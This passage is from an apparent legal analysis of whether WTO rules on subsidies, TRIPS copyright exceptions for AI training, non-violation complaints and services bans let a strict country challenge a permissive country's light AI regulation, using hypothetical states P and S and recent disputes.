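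S faces another difficulty if the developer sells its model to an independent robot maker. In *US – Softwood Lumber IV* (2004), the Appellate Body held that investigators cannot assume that a subsidy to the producer of an input has passed to an unrelated company that buys the input. S would have to show that the robot maker paid less for the model because of P's help.

### The Inflation Reduction Act ruling

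A January 2026 panel report shows the kind of government support that subsidy law covers. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave American clean-energy projects tax credits, with a bonus for projects that used only American steel and iron in certain parts and a minimum share of American manufactured components, starting at 40 percent for most projects. China complained in March 2024.

Zhou's *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* explains how the panel applied the SCM tests. The panel compared companies that received the credits with taxpayers that did not qualify, and found that the United States had forgone revenue. It also found a subsidy when companies took the money as a payment or transferred the credit to someone else. Because the bonus depended on using domestic goods, it was a prohibited subsidy, and China did not have to prove adverse effects. The panel recommended that the United States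 withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026.

The United States had not disputed these violations, so the panel's subsidy findings faced little challenge. The only American defence was that the bonus protected public morals against Chinese practices such as forced labour, theft and unfair competition. The panel did not believe this was the bonus's purpose. American officials had promoted the law as a source of jobs and energy security, and a project built with Chinese steel still received the basic credit. China also submitted American policies on semiconductors and AI "dominance" as evidence. According to Naidu, the panel thought such evidence cast doubt on whether the United States had a broad moral objection to "non-market" conduct.

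A government that supports its AI industry could easily make the same mistake. If P gave a tax credit to data centres on condition that they used chips made in P, the chips would be goods, the credit would be forgone revenue, and the condition would make the subsidy prohibited. P's exemption from safety testing involves no forgone revenue and no condition about domestic goods.

The United States appealed in February 2026, although the Appellate Body has no members to hear the case. On the day the appeal came before WTO members, the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to start filling the vacancies (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). American representatives accused the panel of taking "flawed legal shortcuts" (The Daily Star, *US appeals WTO ruling in dispute by China over clean energy subsidies*). WTO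 members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so the October deadline never became binding.

### Is the fisheries agreement a model?

The WTO's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies comes closest in trade law to a subsidy treaty that protects something other than competitors. Members adopted it in June 2022, and it entered into force in September 2025. It prohibits subsidies to vessels or operators engaged in illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing. It also restricts subsidies for fishing overfished stocks and prohibits subsidies for fishing on parts of the high seas that no regional fisheries body manages. A complainant does not have to show that the subsidy caused anyone to lose a sale.

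An AI version could ban governments from giving money, cheap computing power or tax breaks to developers that release models without testing them. S could then object that P was funding a dangerous product, even if S had no robot industry to injure. Members would also need to extend the ban to services, or it would not cover most AI.

The fisheries agreement would not solve the problem of P's exemption, because it uses the SCM Agreement's definition of a subsidy, including the requirement of a financial contribution. A country that lets vessels fish illegally but pays them nothing does not breach the agreement. An AI treaty modelled on it would leave P free to require no tests as long as P gave its developers no public support. Such a treaty could still matter a great deal for governments that regulate AI lightly but spend heavily on it.

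Members would also have to decide who determines that a developer has broken the rules. In fisheries, a coastal country can make that finding about fishing in its own waters, and so can the country whose flag the vessel flies or a regional fisheries body. Each must have evidence and follow a fair procedure, and the subsidising government must then stop the payments for a time. Under an AI treaty, S could make the finding when a model caused damage on its territory, but P would probably be reluctant to let S decide which of P's companies can receive support.

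Fisheries negotiators started work in 2001 and took 21 years to reach even this limited agreement, which leaves broader rules on overcapacity and overfishing for later. The agreement will lapse four years after it enters into force unless members adopt comprehensive rules by then or decide to keep it.

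## Can copyright rules that favour AI training be challenged?

Training a model takes huge amounts of text, images and music, and developers save money if they can copy all of it without permission. If Country P's copyright law allowed this, Country S could bring a much stronger WTO complaint than over a missing safety test, because TRIPS sets minimum standards that a government can breach by doing too little. In the WTO's *China – Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights* (2025), the arbitrators agreed with an earlier panel that those standards generally oblige governments to pass laws.

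TRIPS incorporates most of the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty that gives authors the exclusive right to authorise copies of their works. P owes this protection to authors from other WTO members but not to its own, so it could let developers copy domestic novels for free as long as they paid for foreign ones. P must also give copyright owners effective ways to enforce their rights, so it could breach TRIPS even with a strict copyright law if its courts never applied it.

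P might argue that training does not involve copyright at all, because TRIPS does not protect ideas or mathematical concepts and a developer extracts statistical patterns from copies that nobody reads. But the developer normally has to copy the books first, and the Berne Convention covers copying "in any manner or form". P would therefore probably need Article 13 of TRIPS, which allows exceptions to copyright that pass what lawyers call the three-step test. P would have to prove that its exception is confined to certain special cases, does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and does not unreasonably prejudice the right holder's legitimate interests.

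### Music in American bars

The leading WTO ruling on the three-step test in copyright concerns background music. In 1998, the United States allowed many businesses to play music from radio and television without paying songwriters. Any restaurant or bar smaller than 3,750 square feet (about 350 square metres) qualified, as did any shop smaller than 2,000 square feet. Larger businesses qualified if they limited their equipment, for example to at most six loudspeakers. An older "homestyle" exemption covered businesses that used an ordinary domestic radio or television. After 1998, both sides in the dispute understood it to cover, for music, only broadcasts of operas, musicals and similar works.

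The European Communities challenged both exemptions. In the WTO's *United States – Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act* (2000), the panel held that a "special case" must be clearly defined and narrow in scope, but that a government need not show that its policy aim is legitimate. The business exemption was clearly defined, but according to a study that the Europeans submitted, it covered about 70 percent of restaurants, 73 percent of bars and 45 percent of shops. The panel concluded that it was too broad to be a special case. The United States wanted to exclude from the count businesses that played no music or would turn off the radio rather than pay. The panel refused because any of them could start playing free music at any time.

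On the second step, the panel held that an exception conflicts with normal exploitation if the free uses compete with the ways right holders normally earn money from a right and deprive them of significant income. It also counted uses that were likely to become economically important. The United States argued that collecting societies, which license music on behalf of songwriters, had licensed only 10.5 to 19 percent of restaurants even before 1998. The panel replied that owners may fail to license a use because enforcement is too expensive or because the law already exempts it. If existing practice defined normal exploitation, a government could justify almost any exception by pointing to the lack of licences.

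On the third step, the panel asked whether the exemption caused, or could cause, an unreasonable loss of income. The United States estimated that European right holders lost at most about 710,000 dollars a year through the two largest collecting societies. The Europeans estimated that right holders of all nationalities lost 53.65 million. The panel did not choose between the figures but held that the United States had failed to prove that the harm was reasonable. The business exemption thus failed all three steps. The homestyle exemption passed them because American courts had applied it narrowly and there was no evidence that anyone had ever tried to license bars to play broadcasts of operas.

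The United States paid little for its breach. According to USTR's *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act*, arbitrators valued the European loss at 1.1 million dollars a year in 2001. The United States later paid 3.3 million dollars into a fund for music copyright holders to cover three years. The arrangement expired in December 2004, but the country was still filing status reports on the dispute in May 2023, according to the WTO's *United States* (2023).

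### The exceptions developers rely on

Several governments now let developers copy protected works for training, on different terms:

| Jurisdiction | What developers may copy without permission | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Works used for purposes other than enjoying them | No unreasonable prejudice to the copyright owner |
| Singapore | Works used for computational data analysis | Lawful access, and no use of the copies for other purposes |
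| European Union | Works used for text and data mining | Lawful access, and owners may opt out of commercial mining |
| United States | Whatever courts accept as fair use | Four factors, including the effect on the market for the work |

Japan's exception, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, took effect in 2019. It allows commercial training and gives copyright owners no right to opt out. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs has published guidance on how the article applies to AI, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). WIPR's *Is Japan still a machine learning paradise* explains that, under the official interpretation, a developer loses the exception if any of its purposes is to let people enjoy the work. A developer that trained a model to reproduce one illustrator's drawings would probably not qualify.

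Singapore already had a fair use defence, but it was too unpredictable for companies that wanted to mine data. Parliament therefore added a specific exception in 2021, after a consultation that began in 2016, according to Reed Smith's *Text and data mining in Singapore*. The exception extends to commercial training, and copyright owners cannot remove it by contract. The government is now reconsidering the details. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (2026) appeared in January, and the Ministry of Law's *Public Consultation on AI and IP* (2026) followed in August. The ministry asked whether the exception is clear enough and how the lawful access requirement and safeguards for owners should work in practice.

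Tech Policy Press' *AI Training and Copyright Infringement* raises the question of whether Japan and Singapore are havens for AI training. Their governments' motives may be more domestic. CEPA's *AI Boom or Copyright Doom* attributes both countries' copyright rules to a belief that AI can raise productivity as their populations age, and reports that pressure from copyright owners is leading both governments to encourage licensing deals.

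In the United States, judges decide case by case whether training is fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta, although the judge in Meta's case warned that copying for AI training will often be illegal. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had copied case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the ruling leaves open whether training generative AI is fair use, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). The main lawsuits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending that month, according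 to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (November 2026).

### Do the exceptions pass the test?

Whether training is a "special case" depends on what a panel compares it with. Suppose 20 companies train models in P, while 100,000 businesses and schools copy protected works for other purposes. P's exception covers all 20 developers but only a tiny fraction of those who copy. In the American case, the panel looked at restaurants, bars and shops because the Berne Convention's negotiators had specifically wanted such places to pay. P could say that the negotiators did not have machine learning in mind. S would answer that 20 developers can copy almost every book in existence, so the number of companies does not show how much is copied.

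Wolters Kluwer's *From TRIPS to Training Data* concludes that Japan's exception, read broadly, fits poorly with this first step. That seems right, since the exception covers every use that does not involve enjoying the work, not just training. Singapore has a better case because its law names the permitted activity and attaches conditions to it. Fair use is the least precise of the three. The homestyle exemption was also loosely worded, but it passed because American courts had applied it fairly consistently for two decades, and they have no comparable record on AI.

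The second step poses the greatest risk to developers, because a market for training licences now exists. A newspaper that sells its archive to one developer loses income if another can copy the archive for free in P. P could not defend its rule by pointing to the absence of paid licences there, since the panel rejected the idea that a government can exempt a use and then cite the lack of licences as proof that nobody expects to be paid. Developers also argue that they could never negotiate with the copyright owners of billions of web pages. The United States made a similar argument about licensing thousands of small bars, but the business exemption still failed.

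P's best reply is that the panel did not treat every profitable use of a work as part of its normal exploitation. The homestyle exemption survived because no one would have licensed the music, and probably no one would license most forum posts and amateur web pages either. An exception limited to such material would have a good chance of passing, but one that also covers novels, newspapers and recorded music would not unless P could show that training licences will remain commercially unimportant.

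S could also argue that models trained on novels produce cheap text that competes with the novels, as Wolters Kluwer suggests. This argument is weaker than the one about licences, because copyright has never protected a novelist from other people's original novels, and much of what a model writes does not copy any particular book. A panel would have to decide whether the lost sales result from the copying itself or from lawful competition that the copying makes possible.

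S would also have difficulty relying on lost sales. In the American case, the panel assessed normal exploitation mainly in the market of the country that had created the exception. If P is a small country that trains models for the rest of the world, most of the lost book sales would occur elsewhere. The lost licence fees would be easier to locate in P because the copying happens there.

On the third step, Japan can point out that its exception excludes uses that unreasonably harm the copyright owner, a limit that closely tracks Article 13. That would help only if Japanese courts enforced it. American courts can similarly reject a fair use defence when copying damages the market for a work. Singapore's requirement of lawful access prevents some harm, because a developer may have to buy a subscription before it can copy the contents. But a company could copy a publisher's entire archive through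 a subscription priced for one reader, perhaps 200 dollars a year.

P could try to reduce the harm by making developers pay into a fund for authors. The records of the Berne Convention's 1967 revision conference suggest that this could work, but only at the third step. In the conference's photocopying example, if a company made a fairly large number of copies, paying the authors could make the harm reasonable, but copying that conflicted with normal exploitation was "not permitted at all". An exception that failed the second step would therefore fail the test even with a levy.

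An opt-out might be a better solution, since owners who wanted to sell licences could reserve their works. But the Berne Convention forbids countries from making copyright depend on formalities, and S could argue that a compulsory opt-out register is a formality. P would be safer if it accepted any clear statement from the owner, including a machine-readable notice on a website.

A blanket exception in P, with no opt-out, payment or protection against market harm, would probably fail the three-step test in Article 13. Japan's exception is vulnerable if Japanese courts interpret it broadly, and Singapore's might pass the first step but fail the second. S would find American law hard to attack as a whole, because judges can apply fair use in a way that complies with Article 13. S would do better to wait for a line of appeal rulings that allowed developers to copy works for which licences were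 available. Even if training exceptions comply, a developer may need permission for other acts. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test)* (2025) argues that text and data mining exceptions do not cover all unlicensed AI development.

No known WTO complaint has tested any of these exceptions. Governments have reason to hesitate before bringing one, since a strict ruling against Japan could also endanger the complainant's own law. The EU's exception for commercial mining is narrower than Japan's, but it too lets developers copy works without payment unless the owners have opted out.

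### The EU's case against China

S might also argue that P's copyright law undermines S's own. This argument would rely on a dispute over anti-suit injunctions, court orders that forbid a company to pursue a lawsuit in another country. The dispute concerned patents that manufacturers must use to meet technical standards, such as those for mobile networks. Owners of these patents promise to license them on fair terms, and disagreements over price often lead to lawsuits in several countries at once.

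At the request of manufacturers, Chinese courts ordered patent owners not to start or continue cases abroad, with fines of up to 1 million yuan a day for disobedience. The EU complained that this policy violated TRIPS. The panel rejected the argument that the policy interfered with patents in other countries, because it thought TRIPS required China only to protect patents within its own legal system. The EU appealed through an arbitration procedure the two sides had agreed on in 2023, because the Appellate Body could not hear the case.

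In July 2025, the WTO arbitrators reversed the panel. Article 1.1 of TRIPS requires members to "give effect" to the agreement, and the arbitrators held that each member must do so without frustrating the systems of protection that other members run in their own territories. They reasoned that these systems could not function if one government could stop patent owners from using the rights that another had granted. China's policy breached this duty because it kept owners from enforcing foreign patents and put pressure on them in licence negotiations. The Chinese courts' criteria for issuing the orders did not include the owners' ability to exercise those foreign rights.

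The South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) argues that the award departs from the established reading of Article 1.1 and threatens national autonomy. Miyaoka (2025), in *中国の禁訴令に関するパネル報告及び仲裁判断（WT/DS611）*, acknowledges that critics may accuse the arbitrators of reading more into the article than its words contain. But because every member has to implement the agreement, he considers it logical to infer a duty not to actively obstruct other members' implementation.

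P's training exception would not breach a duty of that kind. An author in S keeps every right under S's law, including the right to sue over copying in S. P has only declined to prohibit copying in P. The arbitrators accepted that TRIPS does not create a supranational system for enforcing rights across borders, and they said that what counts as frustration depends on the provision and the circumstances. S could argue that free copying in P destroys the market for training licences everywhere, but that would extend the award from obstruction to economic effects. Article 13 gives S a much more direct argument against the copying in P.

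The award would matter if P went further and shielded its developers from foreign courts, for example by ordering authors to drop a lawsuit in S or fining them for bringing one. That would closely resemble China's policy, and S would have a strong case even if P's own copyright exception were lawful. It would be harder to say whether S could challenge a refusal by P's courts to enforce its judgments, because the author could still sue in S and collect from any assets the developer held there. The award formally binds only China and the EU, although a later panel would probably take it seriously.

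Authors in S may have little basis to sue at home if the copying took place in P. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the developer Stability AI in England but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened there. In November 2025, the High Court held that the finished model was not itself an infringing copy, since it did not store Getty's photographs. S could change its own law in response. Under the EU's AI Act, developers are already expected to respect European copyright opt-outs wherever they train.

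According to The Brussels Times' *WTO ruling favoring EU forces China to end patent lawsuit injunction policy*, China told the WTO that it had withdrawn its policy, citing a September 2025 notice from its Supreme People's Court. The European Commission said it would keep monitoring compliance. China IPR's *China's ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026) casts doubt on whether the court has publicly repudiated the doctrine, since official Chinese materials still restate the legal test for such orders.

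### Authors, but not the public

A successful TRIPS complaint would require P to protect copyright owners, but P could comply without changing the rest of its AI rules. Suppose a developer in P paid for every book and photograph it used, then released an untested model that helped criminals break into hospital computers. S would have no claim under TRIPS, because the agreement protects intellectual property and the developer had infringed none.

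Under Article 8 of TRIPS, members "may" adopt measures necessary to protect public health, provided that the measures are consistent with the agreement. This would help S defend a safety rule against a complaint from a patent owner, but it does not oblige P to adopt one. TRIPS also does not require P to make developers liable when their models injure people.

Enforcing copyright could still make P less attractive to developers that moved there for free training data. If licences cost a developer 200 million dollars and skipping safety tests saved it only 40 million, the copyright ruling might affect its choice of country more than the testing exemption. But P could keep its exemptions from testing and liability, and a developer that could afford licences would have no reason to leave.

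## Can a country complain when no rule has been broken?

Apart from copyright, Country S has trouble finding a WTO rule that Country P breaks by regulating AI lightly. S would not need to find one to bring a non-violation complaint. GATT Article XXIII:1(b), quoted in the WTO's report on *Japan – Film* (1998), lets a member complain when another member's measure takes away a benefit of the agreement, "whether or not it conflicts with the provisions of this Agreement".

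This kind of complaint protects tariff bargains. Suppose P cuts its tariff on robots from 20 to 10 percent in return for a similar cut by S. If P then pays its own robot makers a subsidy worth 10 percent of the price, S's exporters gain nothing, although P has kept its promise. In *EEC – Oilseeds* (1990), the United States complained that the European Economic Community had promised duty-free entry for oilseeds and then paid processors to buy European crops. The panel agreed that the payments impaired the value of the promise. It reasoned that governments would be reluctant to make tariff concessions if they had no redress in such cases.

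### Kodak's complaint

The leading WTO ruling arose from Kodak's failure to win more of the Japanese market for photographic film, where Fuji was dominant. The United States blamed the Japanese government and challenged 16 measures, some dating from the 1960s. It said the measures kept foreign film out of the usual wholesale channels, restricted the large shops that might have stocked it, and limited the promotions that importers could offer. It argued that they cancelled out the tariff cuts Japan had made on film in three rounds of trade negotiations.

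The panel required the United States to prove three things:

- Japan had applied a measure.
- The United States had a benefit under GATT.
- The measure had nullified or impaired that benefit.

The panel read "measure" broadly. Non-binding official guidance to an industry could count, as long as it gave companies enough reason to follow it. Non-financial help could also count. According to the WTO's text of the findings, an industrial policy that makes a sector more efficient could in some circumstances upset competition between domestic and imported products and justify a complaint. This helps S, because P gives its developers no money.

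The benefit is a chance to compete on the terms that the tariff cut implied, not a guaranteed volume of sales. The complainant must also have reasonably expected that benefit, so it cannot complain about a measure that it should have anticipated when it negotiated the tariff. The panel presumed that the United States had not anticipated measures that Japan introduced after the negotiations but had anticipated earlier ones. Either side could rebut these presumptions with evidence.

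To show impairment, the United States had to prove that a measure had made more than a trivial contribution to upsetting the competitive relationship between imported and domestic film, but it failed to do so. Japanese wholesalers did tend to carry a single brand, but this pattern appeared to have developed largely for commercial reasons and to have begun before the main measures. The law on large shops did not distinguish between those that sold foreign film and those that did not. The panel stressed that the United States could not rely on the structure of the market alone and had to trace it to the government.

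Complainants rarely win these cases. The panel found that GATT panels or working parties had examined the substance of such claims in only eight earlier disputes in almost fifty years. Complainants won three of the rulings that GATT members later adopted, and none is known to have won on this ground since the WTO opened in 1995. The panel called the remedy exceptional because governments negotiate the rules they agree to follow and seldom expect complaints about lawful conduct. Article 26.1 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules therefore requires the complainant to provide a "detailed justification".

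A country that wins its complaint still cannot require the other government to repeal its measure. Under the same article, the panel recommends a "mutually satisfactory adjustment", which may consist of compensation such as a lower tariff. If the two sides disagree about the amount, an arbitrator can suggest non-binding terms. S could therefore win its case against P without any additional safety testing taking place.

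### Paying for looser rules with a tariff cut

The economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger argue in *Domestic Policies, National Sovereignty, and International Economic Institutions* (2001) that this weak remedy could remove the pressure to lower standards without any international agreement on what the standards should be.

Suppose P charges a 10 percent tariff on household robots. A robot from S costs 10,000 dollars at the border and 11,000 after the tariff, and P's own robots also sell for 11,000. P imports 10,000 robots a year from S, worth 100 million dollars. P then repeals a testing rule that applied to robots developed on its territory. Its robot makers save 400 dollars a robot and lower their price to 10,600. Some buyers switch to P's robots, and imports from S fall to 80 million dollars.

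If S won a non-violation complaint, P could settle it by cutting its tariff from 10 to 6 percent. A robot from S would then also cost 10,600 dollars, and imports would return to about 100 million. P might still want to drop the test because it considers it a waste of money. But the repeal would no longer help P take sales from S, since P's robot makers would face as much foreign competition as before.

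Bagwell and Staiger argue that a government that can set any tariff it likes has no need to protect an industry by weakening safety or environmental rules, because a tariff protects it better. Once a trade agreement caps the tariff, the government is tempted to loosen those rules instead. Their solution is to let each government choose its own standards, provided that foreign exporters keep the same access to its market as before.

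This principle also applies when a government tightens its rules. If S introduced a test that cost its own robot makers 400 dollars a robot, buyers in S would switch to imports, and fear of this might stop S from introducing the test. Under Bagwell and Staiger's principle, S could raise its tariff from 10 to 14 percent and bring imports back to their old level. But WTO law would require S to renegotiate its tariff under GATT Article XXVIII, and exporting countries could withdraw concessions of their own if S did not compensate them. The non-violation complaint therefore implements only the part of the principle that applies when a government loosens its rules.

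The logic holds if one country's standards affect other countries only through trade, as the basic model assumes. That may be nearly true of a rule about factory lighting, but an AI model can hurt people abroad directly. If P's untested model caused 50 million dollars of damage in S, P could cut its tariff and restore S's robot sales without reducing that damage.

The tariff cut also requires measuring how many sales S has lost because of P's looser rules. In the example, imports fell by 20 million dollars and nothing else changed. In practice, P's robots might also have improved, or S's currency might have risen. *Japan – Film* suggests a panel would not assume the government was responsible.

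### Why it does little about AI

The complaint protects S's sales into P, but S mostly worries about P's exports. Suppose P's developer exports 100,000 robots a year, worth $1 billion, while P imports $100 million worth from S. S could use P's tariff promise to seek an adjustment for sales lost in P, but not for sales its robot makers lost at home or in third countries, because the promise covers only P's market. A small regulatory haven might import hardly any robots, leaving S almost nothing to claim.

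Timing is another obstacle. If P's tariff promise dates from 1994, S could easily show that it had not foreseen an exemption for AI, but it would struggle to show that it had expected AI testing, because no such tests existed. If P introduced a test in 2024 and repealed it in 2026, its robot makers would be in the same position as in 1994. S would have a better case if P had required tests for all machinery since before 1994 and then exempted machines that contain AI, or if P had agreed to the tariff while its AI test was in force.

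If P has never regulated AI, S might be unable to point to any measure. GATT Article XXIII:1(c) allows a still rarer claim, the situation complaint, which covers benefits lost because of "any other situation". No panel has ever ruled on one. P could also block a ruling against it, because WTO members can adopt reports on situation complaints only by consensus, whereas they adopt other reports unless everyone objects.

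Online services bear no tariff, so P could not make up for its looser rules by cutting one. GATS has its own non-violation claim, in Article XXIII:3, but it protects only benefits that a member could reasonably have expected from a specific commitment. S therefore has no claim unless P has made a commitment on computer services. If P has, the remedy is formally stronger than under GATT because the adjustment may include changing or withdrawing the measure, though P could instead offer to open another service sector. S would again have to show that it had lost customers in P.

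P could even bring this kind of claim against S. In *EC – Asbestos*, Canada argued that the French ban had taken away benefits it expected from European tariff promises, even if the ban was lawful. The Appellate Body accepted in 2001 that such a complaint can target a health measure. But Canada had lost on the facts, because the panel thought Canada should have anticipated a ban on a product with well-known dangers. If S introduced a safety test for cars that contain AI, P could bring the same complaint. S could answer that governments have discussed the dangers of AI for years, though that answer would be weaker for a tariff promise made in 1994.

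### The TRIPS moratorium ends

Until 2026, WTO members could not use this kind of complaint in disputes over intellectual property. The negotiators of TRIPS disagreed about whether such complaints made sense in an agreement that sets minimum standards and contains no tariff promises. Article 64.2 therefore excluded non-violation and situation complaints for five years, until the end of 1999. Under Article 64.3, the TRIPS Council, the WTO body that oversees the agreement, had to examine their "scope and modalities" and make recommendations. The Council never agreed on any, and from 2001 ministers repeatedly renewed a promise not to bring the complaints.

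The renewals stopped at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, which closed on 30 March 2026. The United States had long wanted the moratorium to lapse, but it offered to extend it if members also extended the separate moratorium on e-commerce duties until the end of 2030. Joseph Barloon, the American ambassador to the WTO, told members in May that 164 of them had supported this compromise and two had not (Barloon (2026), in *WTO General Council Meeting*). The offer expired at that meeting. Barloon said that the moratorium "will not be resurrected" and that members could now bring complaints.

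WTO members disagree about whether a country can bring such a complaint under TRIPS. The United States and Switzerland argue that Article 64.1 imports GATT's dispute rules in full, including non-violation complaints, and that the moratorium only suspended these complaints. They also argue that panels can work out the scope and modalities case by case if ministers give no guidance. The American delegation told the WTO in December 2025 that the availability of these claims "is the rule; their non-application is the exception", according to *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026).

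Most other members disagree. Colombia worries mainly about price controls on medicines. It cited a rich country that had cut the monthly cost of insulin from 400 dollars to 35, and warned that another government could challenge such a policy for depriving patent owners of expected profits, even if the country respected every patent. The African Group, India and many other developing countries go further and argue that such claims cannot succeed under TRIPS, because nobody can say what benefit a government expects from the agreement beyond compliance with its rules. Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea have also opposed using these complaints for intellectual property.

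At a TRIPS Council meeting in April 2026, Bangladesh, Colombia and India argued that the complaints remained unavailable despite the lapse. Brazil, China, Thailand and the least developed countries appeared to agree, according to Kanth (2026), a Third World Network report that relies on unnamed participants.

Viviana Munoz Tellez and Nirmalya Syam make the legal case for this view in the South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026). They argue that Article 64.3 requires ministers to approve recommendations by consensus, and that failing to extend a moratorium is not a decision that complaints apply. They cite Hungary's 1999 statement on behalf of a group of Central European countries, made before the original five years ran out, that complaints would remain inadmissible until ministers had decided. In their view, the moratorium was a political promise, and its end did not change the legal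 position.

The American reading fits the text better. Article 64.2 excludes the complaints "for a period of five years", which suggests that the exclusion was meant to be temporary. Article 64.3 allows ministers to extend that period only by consensus, which suggests that it ends if they do not agree. The South Centre's best evidence is what governments have said and done since 1999, but the United States and Switzerland objected throughout, so a panel might doubt that there was ever a common understanding. Munoz Tellez and Syam concede that a panel could rule against them.

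Getting a complaint admitted would be much easier than winning it. Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks the conditions for winning are very difficult to meet under TRIPS (*The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*, 2026). A tariff promise implies a certain price advantage over domestic goods, which a panel can compare with what exporters received. TRIPS promises an author legal rights, but not a level of income. No panel has ever decided such a case under TRIPS, so the first one would have to choose the baseline for comparison itself.

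### Could S now attack AI training exceptions?

The lapse matters for AI because developers depend heavily on copyright exceptions. Burcu Kilic, a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, warned the week before the conference that a government could use a non-violation complaint to challenge an exception without showing that it breached TRIPS (Kilic, 2026, *The Moratorium the AI Industry Cannot Afford to Lose*). She argued that the legal basis for AI training could then become "globally contestable". She thought the United States would make a strategic mistake if it secured duty-free downloads but let the TRIPS moratorium lapse, because American developers rely on fair use.

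*The TRIPS NVC Moratorium Lapsed. That's the Real Story* (2026), published on the same website after the conference, similarly argues that the copyright industry has the lawyers and the political experience to persuade governments to bring complaints, and that it already objects to training exceptions. The article does not predict that a case is imminent or that one would succeed.

If P lets developers copy books for training and a panel finds that the exception passes the three-step test, S could still argue that P had deprived S's authors of licence fees, perhaps 30 million dollars a year. The United States and Switzerland, the main supporters of non-violation complaints, have said that these complaints could not be used against measures covered by a TRIPS exception. If a panel agreed, the new claim would add little to the ordinary one, because it could not reach an exception that passed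 the test, and an exception that failed would already be unlawful. Kilic's warning is therefore strongest if a panel rejects that limit.

If a panel did reject it, S would still have to show what its authors could reasonably have expected when P accepted TRIPS. P would say that nobody in 1994 expected fees from AI developers, so nobody has lost them. S would answer that authors expected to control valuable copying, whatever machine did it. P's argument is stronger, because TRIPS already contained the three-step test in 1994, which showed that governments could create new exceptions. *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* makes a comparable argument about medicines, that price controls are so common that no government could claim to be surprised by them.

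Gervais thinks weaknesses in enforcement are more plausible targets. P might have a strict copyright law but let developers keep their training data secret, so that authors could never prove that a company had copied their books. Even if a panel found that P's courts met the minimum requirements of TRIPS, S could try to argue that the secrecy had made the authors' rights worthless. This claim is more promising than an attack on an exception, since TRIPS leads authors to expect a practical way to use their rights. The adjustment might be a payment to authors, and P could keep its secrecy rule.

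The complaint could influence P without reaching a panel. Gervais and the South Centre both expect governments to use it as a threat in trade negotiations. A small country that exports most of its goods to S might narrow its training exception to avoid years of litigation over an untested legal theory. The threat would work less well against the United States or Japan, which can afford lawyers and could bring complaints of their own. The end of the moratorium may therefore restrain small havens more than the large countries where most AI training happens.

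As far as is publicly known, members had not restored the moratorium by early December 2026. China told the General Council in May that it wanted a new one as part of a wider deal on e-commerce, according to the Third World Network. Kanth reported that by September only Brazil still opposed the longer e-commerce extension. The General Council made no decisions at its October meeting (Law360). The TRIPS Council met again on 12 and 13 November, but the opening summary in the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026) does not mention the moratorium.

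No government is known to have filed a non-violation complaint under TRIPS since the moratorium lapsed. *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* predicts that none will, partly because the United States, the leading supporter of such complaints, has not brought a WTO case since 2019. One reason for doubt, according to the article, is that Jamieson Greer, the United States Trade Representative, had recently spoken favourably of the remedy.

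## Can strict countries refuse AI from permissive ones?

Country S has better prospects if it refuses Country P's AI and waits for P to complain. Two WTO disputes have followed this pattern. Antigua and Barbuda, which licensed online betting companies, sued the United States for banning those companies' services. Panama sued Argentina for penalising companies from countries that did not share tax information. Antigua won and Panama lost, but neither result depended on whether the stricter country's concerns were justified.

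### Antigua against the United States

American federal laws, including the Wire Act of 1961, make it a crime to run a business that takes bets by wire across state or national borders. Antigua complained in 2003 that these laws shut its companies out of a market that the United States had promised to open under GATS. The American schedule of commitments put no limits on the cross-border supply of "other recreational services (except sporting)" and did not mention gambling. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services (DS 285)*, note that the panel thought the United States might have made the commitment by accident but still held it to the text.

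The United States argued that it had kept the promise, because GATS Article XVI forbids limits on the number of suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas" and a criminal ban contains no numbers. In its *US – Gambling* ruling (2005), the Appellate Body reasoned that zero is a quantity, so a ban amounts to a "zero quota". A country that has fully opened a sector to cross-border supply may not prohibit even one means of delivery, such as the internet.

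Antigua did not need to show discrimination to win this point. Irwin and Weiler observe that a similar rule on goods would fall under GATT's national treatment article, where the complainant must show that foreign goods are treated worse than domestic ones. They agree with the result but accuse the Appellate Body of "a textual fetish and a policy phobia". For S, the ruling means that a ban on an online service can be unlawful even if S also applies the ban to its own companies.

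The United States then relied on the general exceptions, which in GATS cover measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. To decide whether a measure is necessary, a panel weighs the importance of its aim, its contribution to that aim and its effect on trade. The panel then compares the measure with any less restrictive alternative that the complainant proposes. An alternative does not count if the defending country could not realistically carry it out or if it would give less protection than that country has chosen.

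American officials argued that remote gambling encouraged money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling and gambling by children. The panel accepted these concerns and pointed to the speed and anonymity of online betting and how easily operators can set up. It nevertheless held that the United States should have taken up Antigua's invitation to negotiate. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because a panel cannot compare a ban with the unknown outcome of talks. It concluded that the ban was necessary.

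The ban still failed under the chapeau, which forbids arbitrary discrimination and disguised protection. A separate law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies, but not foreign ones, take remote bets on horse races. The United States replied that its criminal laws still applied to everyone, but did not persuade the panel. On this ground alone, the Appellate Body held that the United States had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American and foreign companies.

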